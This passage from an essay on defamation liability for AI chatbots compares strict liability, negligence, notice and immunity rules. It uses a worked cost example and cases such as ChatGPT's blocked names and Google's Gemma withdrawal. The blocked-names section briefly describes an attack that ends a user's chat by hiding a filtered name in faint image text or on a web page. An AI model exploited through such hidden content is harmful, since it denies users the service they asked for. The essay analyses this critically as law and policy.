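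A court applying a negligence rule would look at the harm to the victims instead of the company's legal bills. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Here the check costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm, so a company that left it out would be negligent. A company that bought it should win the remaining cases.

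| Rule | Cost of claims without the check | Cost of claims with the check | Saving | Worth $2 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Negligence | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | Yes |
| Notice | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

These results can reverse if the share of victims who sue changes. If only 3 per cent sue, strict liability costs the company $3 million and the check saves $1.5 million, which is less than the check costs. The company breaks even on the check at 4 per cent under strict liability and at 10 per cent under the notice rule, so the choice between those two rules affects its decision only if the true share lies between those figures. Nobody seems to know the actual share. Brian Hood gave up a strong complaint because of the cost, which suggests that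 many victims never go to court.

Binns and Edwards criticise libel law for concentrating on damages instead of systematically preventing future libels. In the example, the threat of damages leads to prevention, but only because enough people sue. Even then, the company pays $5 million for answers that do $10 million of harm. If the check cost $3 million, it would still prevent more harm than it cost, and a court applying Hand's formula would expect the company to use it. Under strict liability, however, the company would save only $2.5 million in damages, so it would not buy the check.

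Negligence looks best in the table on the assumption that every victim can prove what the company should have done. Mark Walters offered a Georgia court no such evidence against OpenAI. If only 40 per cent of claimants could prove it, the company would expect to pay $2 million without the check, which is what the check costs. If fewer could, the company would have no legal reason to buy the check. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company itself decides which safeguards are worthwhile, including ones that no outsider knows about.

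The rules also create different incentives once the company has bought the check. Its chatbot still gives 500 false and damaging answers a year. Strict liability makes the company pay $2.5 million for them, so it has a reason to look for further improvements or to stop the chatbot from answering the riskiest questions, such as whether a private person has a criminal record. Under negligence, the company has met the standard of care and owes those 500 people nothing.

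A developer's incentives also depend on its size. A small company whose chatbot gives a million answers about named people would expect ten false ones and, on average, one claim every two years. If the check still cost $2 million, neither rule would give the company reason to buy it. Under strict liability it would pay an average of only $50,000 a year, but a single claim would cost $100,000, which might be harder for it to pay than fifty claims would be for Google.

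### Blocked names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off any conversation that mentioned the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Other users found that Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza did too. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI had put a filter between the model and the user that stopped the answer at the name, whatever the question.

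Ars Technica first noticed ChatGPT's block on Hood's name in mid-2023, a few months after his lawyers wrote to OpenAI. It concluded that the other names were probably blocked because of complaints about false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls this mostly speculation. Turley had written publicly about ChatGPT's false story that he had sexually harassed someone, but he had not sued, and he said OpenAI had never contacted him. Zittrain had not asked for a block and did not know why he had one. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to use the GDPR to demand deletion. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. An OpenAI spokesman, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". The filter did not cover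 Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

Techdirt suggests that such blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid "nuisance legal threats", but says they are neither sustainable nor sensible. A notice rule is likely to produce them, because a block costs almost nothing and removes one complainant's grievance. Improving the model costs a great deal, and most of the people who benefit would never have complained.

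The block harms other people. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who cannot get help sorting a class list because one pupil is called David Mayer. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an attacker could end someone's chat by hiding the name in faint lettering in an image. A website's owner could stop ChatGPT from reading a page by putting a blocked name on it. The block on Hood's name also kept users from learning that he had exposed the bribery, which was the true story he wanted people to know.

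The block also protected OpenAI's own product more than it protected the people named. Ars Technica found that it did not apply to OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models. A company using the API could have told its customers that Hood was a criminal unless it had added its own filter. OpenAI's filters have since become more precise.

### The withdrawal of Gemma and cheaper measures

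On 30 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that Google publishes for developers to download. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had produced a false story about a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign, although the campaign took place in 1998. The links given as support led to error pages or unrelated articles. Within days Google removed the whole model from AI Studio, a site where people could try it in a browser. The company said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for answering factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers.

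Liability probably doesn't fully explain such a quick response. Blackburn had not sued, and as a public official she would have had to prove actual malice. But a senator can summon executives to hearings and propose laws. Robby Starbuck says he complained to Google for almost two years without getting its false statements about him corrected. Even a company fully immune from liability would have reason to satisfy someone as powerful as Blackburn, while a private person usually needs the threat of a lawsuit.

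Most of the other measures companies take cost less. A warning that the system makes mistakes costs almost nothing, and it helped OpenAI defend against Walters's claim. A warning helps much less under strict liability, but a company that sells the same product everywhere has little reason to leave it out.

Links to sources are more useful because a reader can check the answer, although the Munich judges did not accept them as a defence for Google. Section 230 and Australia's search exemption protect an operator best when the words on the screen come from somebody else, so they give it a reason to build a system that quotes instead of rewriting. This "quotes only" design, which Henderson and colleagues discuss, would largely prevent invented accusations. But it would repeat word for word the angry client's lie about Ines Harrowby, the accountant in the earlier example. The operator would then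 be in a stronger legal position than if the system had tried to summarise the dispute fairly.

A notice rule makes a company liable only when it knows about an error. This gives developers reason to offer correction forms, but also to make complaining difficult. The Munich publishers had to complain to Google twice, first by letter and email and then through its form. Australia's complaints-based defence addresses this problem by requiring an easily accessible way to complain.

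Regional limits let a company obey a local rule without changing its product elsewhere. Google removed search results about Glenn Niemela and the Quebec businessman A.B. from its Canadian site only. The SPEECH Act gives American companies another reason to prefer this approach, because it makes foreign judgments hard to collect from their assets in the United States. Retraining a model to make fewer mistakes would help people in every country, but a claim in one country rarely justifies the expense.

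### Guessing when the model does not know

Another precaution is to train the model to say when it does not know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, consists of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering only in part. It calls this the hallucination rate.

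Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

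These rates exclude the questions that a model answered correctly, so they are not everyday error rates. Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11 per cent of the rest, which is fewer than 5 per cent of all the questions.

How readily a model declines to answer is at least partly the developer's choice, because guessing does not depend only on how much the model knows. Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon (58 per cent against 48), but it also guessed more often when it did not know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's models went from guessing in 92 per cent of such cases to 51 per cent with the introduction of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

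A model that declines more questions can also give fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) reports that, on an older version of the test, GPT-6 Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly and Argon 50 per cent. Their guessing rates, 51 and 15 per cent, imply that Astra answered about 19 per cent of all the questions wrongly and Argon about 7.5 per cent. Out of every hundred questions, Astra therefore gave 13 more right answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones.

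A student revising for an exam might prefer Astra. But when a user asks whether Harrowby steals from her clients, the user gains from a lucky guess, while Harrowby suffers from an unlucky one and has no say in which model the user chooses. Competition between developers doesn't correct this and may make it worse. In the overall ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes, correct answers on this test count for twice as much as avoiding guesses. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay for some of Harrowby's loss, so it would have a reason to consider that loss.

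The figures could also help claimants under a negligence rule. OpenAI defeated Walters partly with unchallenged expert evidence that it led the industry in reducing errors. A claimant could now ask why a company's model guesses in more than half of such cases when a rival's guesses in one in 25. Someone with a defective-design claim like Ashley MacIsaac's could use the same comparison to show that a safer design exists. The company would respond that a more cautious model gives fewer correct answers, but it could avoid most of that loss by making the model cautious only about accusations against individuals.

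Such caution would not prevent every error. The test measures what models can recall, and its listed subjects do not include the conduct of private people. In the Munich case, Google's system was working from a real article but connected it with the wrong company. A model that readily answers "I don't know" may still make that mistake, because it has an answer to give. Comparing the summary with its source would be more useful in such a case.

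### Over-blocking and the public interest

The main objection to strong liability is that companies will withhold true information as well as false. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a minister took bribes. If the chatbot correctly reports that the minister did, voters benefit, but the operator earns about the same as if the chatbot had declined to answer. If the report is wrong, or the operator cannot prove that it is right, the operator may have to pay damages. The operator therefore has reason to make the chatbot decline more often than the public would want.

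Powerful people are also the most likely to complain. The names that ChatGPT blocked included a mayor, a data protection expert and two well-known professors, all of whom had some public standing. Under a notice rule, a dishonest minister could get an accurate answer about bribes blocked just by complaining, because blocking it is cheaper for the operator than investigating. Asking complainants for evidence reduces this danger. EU law does this when someone wants a search engine to remove links to articles they say are inaccurate. A minister who had taken bribes would struggle to provide such evidence, but Harrowby would also struggle to disprove a vague accusation of theft.

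One argument for making the company pay is that Harrowby can do nothing to prevent the error and may never have used the chatbot. The company designs the system, decides which questions it answers and keeps the revenue. Techdirt would instead hold users liable if they publish a model's output without checking it. That rule is reasonable for a blogger who copies an accusation from a chatbot, but it does not help MacIsaac, who lost a concert because people believed what Google itself had shown them.

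In the invented example, $10 million of harm spread over 100 million answers comes to ten cents an answer. That may be more than the company earns from an answer, which would give it reason to withdraw some of them. This does not show that liability is too strict, because under immunity the harm is the same size but a thousand people bear it instead of the company and its customers. Withdrawal would be a real loss only if the answers are worth more to users and the public than the company can charge for them, as true reports about ministers probably are.

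The company could limit that loss by declining only some requests, so Google's unsubstantiated claim in Munich that liability would make AI search impossible looks exaggerated. If Google leaves out an AI Overview on the minister, a reader can still find newspaper reports of the bribery among the ordinary results. A chatbot can link to a court's judgment instead of describing it. These alternatives are less convenient than a summary, and they will matter less if people stop reading anything but summaries, but they are much better than ending the conversation whenever the minister's name comes up.

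The risk of over-blocking also depends on the defences available. A minister who sued in America would have to prove actual malice, but England's public-interest defence is of little use to an operator that has never seen its chatbot's answer. An English operator therefore has more reason than an American one to suppress a true report about a minister. Parliament could reduce the problem by adapting the defence to automated answers, perhaps making it depend on whether the operator had checked the answer against reliable sources. This would do less harm to people like Harrowby than a general immunity would.

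Henderson and colleagues also reject both broad immunity and broad liability, and want courts to encourage investment in specific technical safeguards. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would leave the matter to ordinary tort law, arguing that statutes written for a particular technology tend to lock in early designs and let the largest companies shape the rules. The Australian reforms offer some support for this view, because their categories of poster and intermediary already fit generated text badly. But courts can develop the law only if cases reach them. Hood's and MacIsaac's did not get that far, and developers in those countries have had to guess which of the four rules applies.

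### Open-weight models

All of these measures depend on the company still controlling the model. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. An operator can offer the public a chatbot using one of these open-weight models, even though the best of them remain behind the leaders. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 58 on its index to Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 to the strongest open-weight model, whose developer had not yet released the weights.

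Suppose a developer learns that its open-weight model calls Harrowby a thief. It can train a corrected version, but it cannot change the copies that people already have or make those people switch. A name filter like ChatGPT's would not help, because that filter was separate from the model. After Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, people who had already downloaded the weights could still generate the story about Blackburn.

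A notice rule therefore achieves little against an open-weight developer. Harrowby can tell the developer about the error, but only the operator can stop the answers. Strict liability for everything that other people's copies generate would give the developer a strong incentive to stop publishing weights. The developer may earn nothing from those copies and cannot know how many answers they give, so it could not estimate its liability or charge for it. If it stopped publishing, researchers and responsible operators would lose access to the weights too.

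It makes more sense to hold the operator liable. A bank that puts an open-weight model on its website can add filters, receive complaints and switch to a better version, and it profits from the service. Current law also seems to support this, since a developer with no part in running a chatbot has a fairly good argument that it did not take part in publishing the answer. The drawback is that the operator may be a tiny company abroad with no money, like the website that misquoted Reuben Binns. If someone runs the model on their own computer, there is no separate operator, though Harrowby is unlikely to suffer much unless that person believes the answer or repeats it.

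A negligence rule could still apply to what the developer did before release, when it had full control. The developer could test how often the model invents accusations about little-known people, publish the results, and train the model to decline questions it cannot answer reliably. Unlike a filter on a website, that training is part of every copy of the model, although anyone who has the weights can reverse it with further training.
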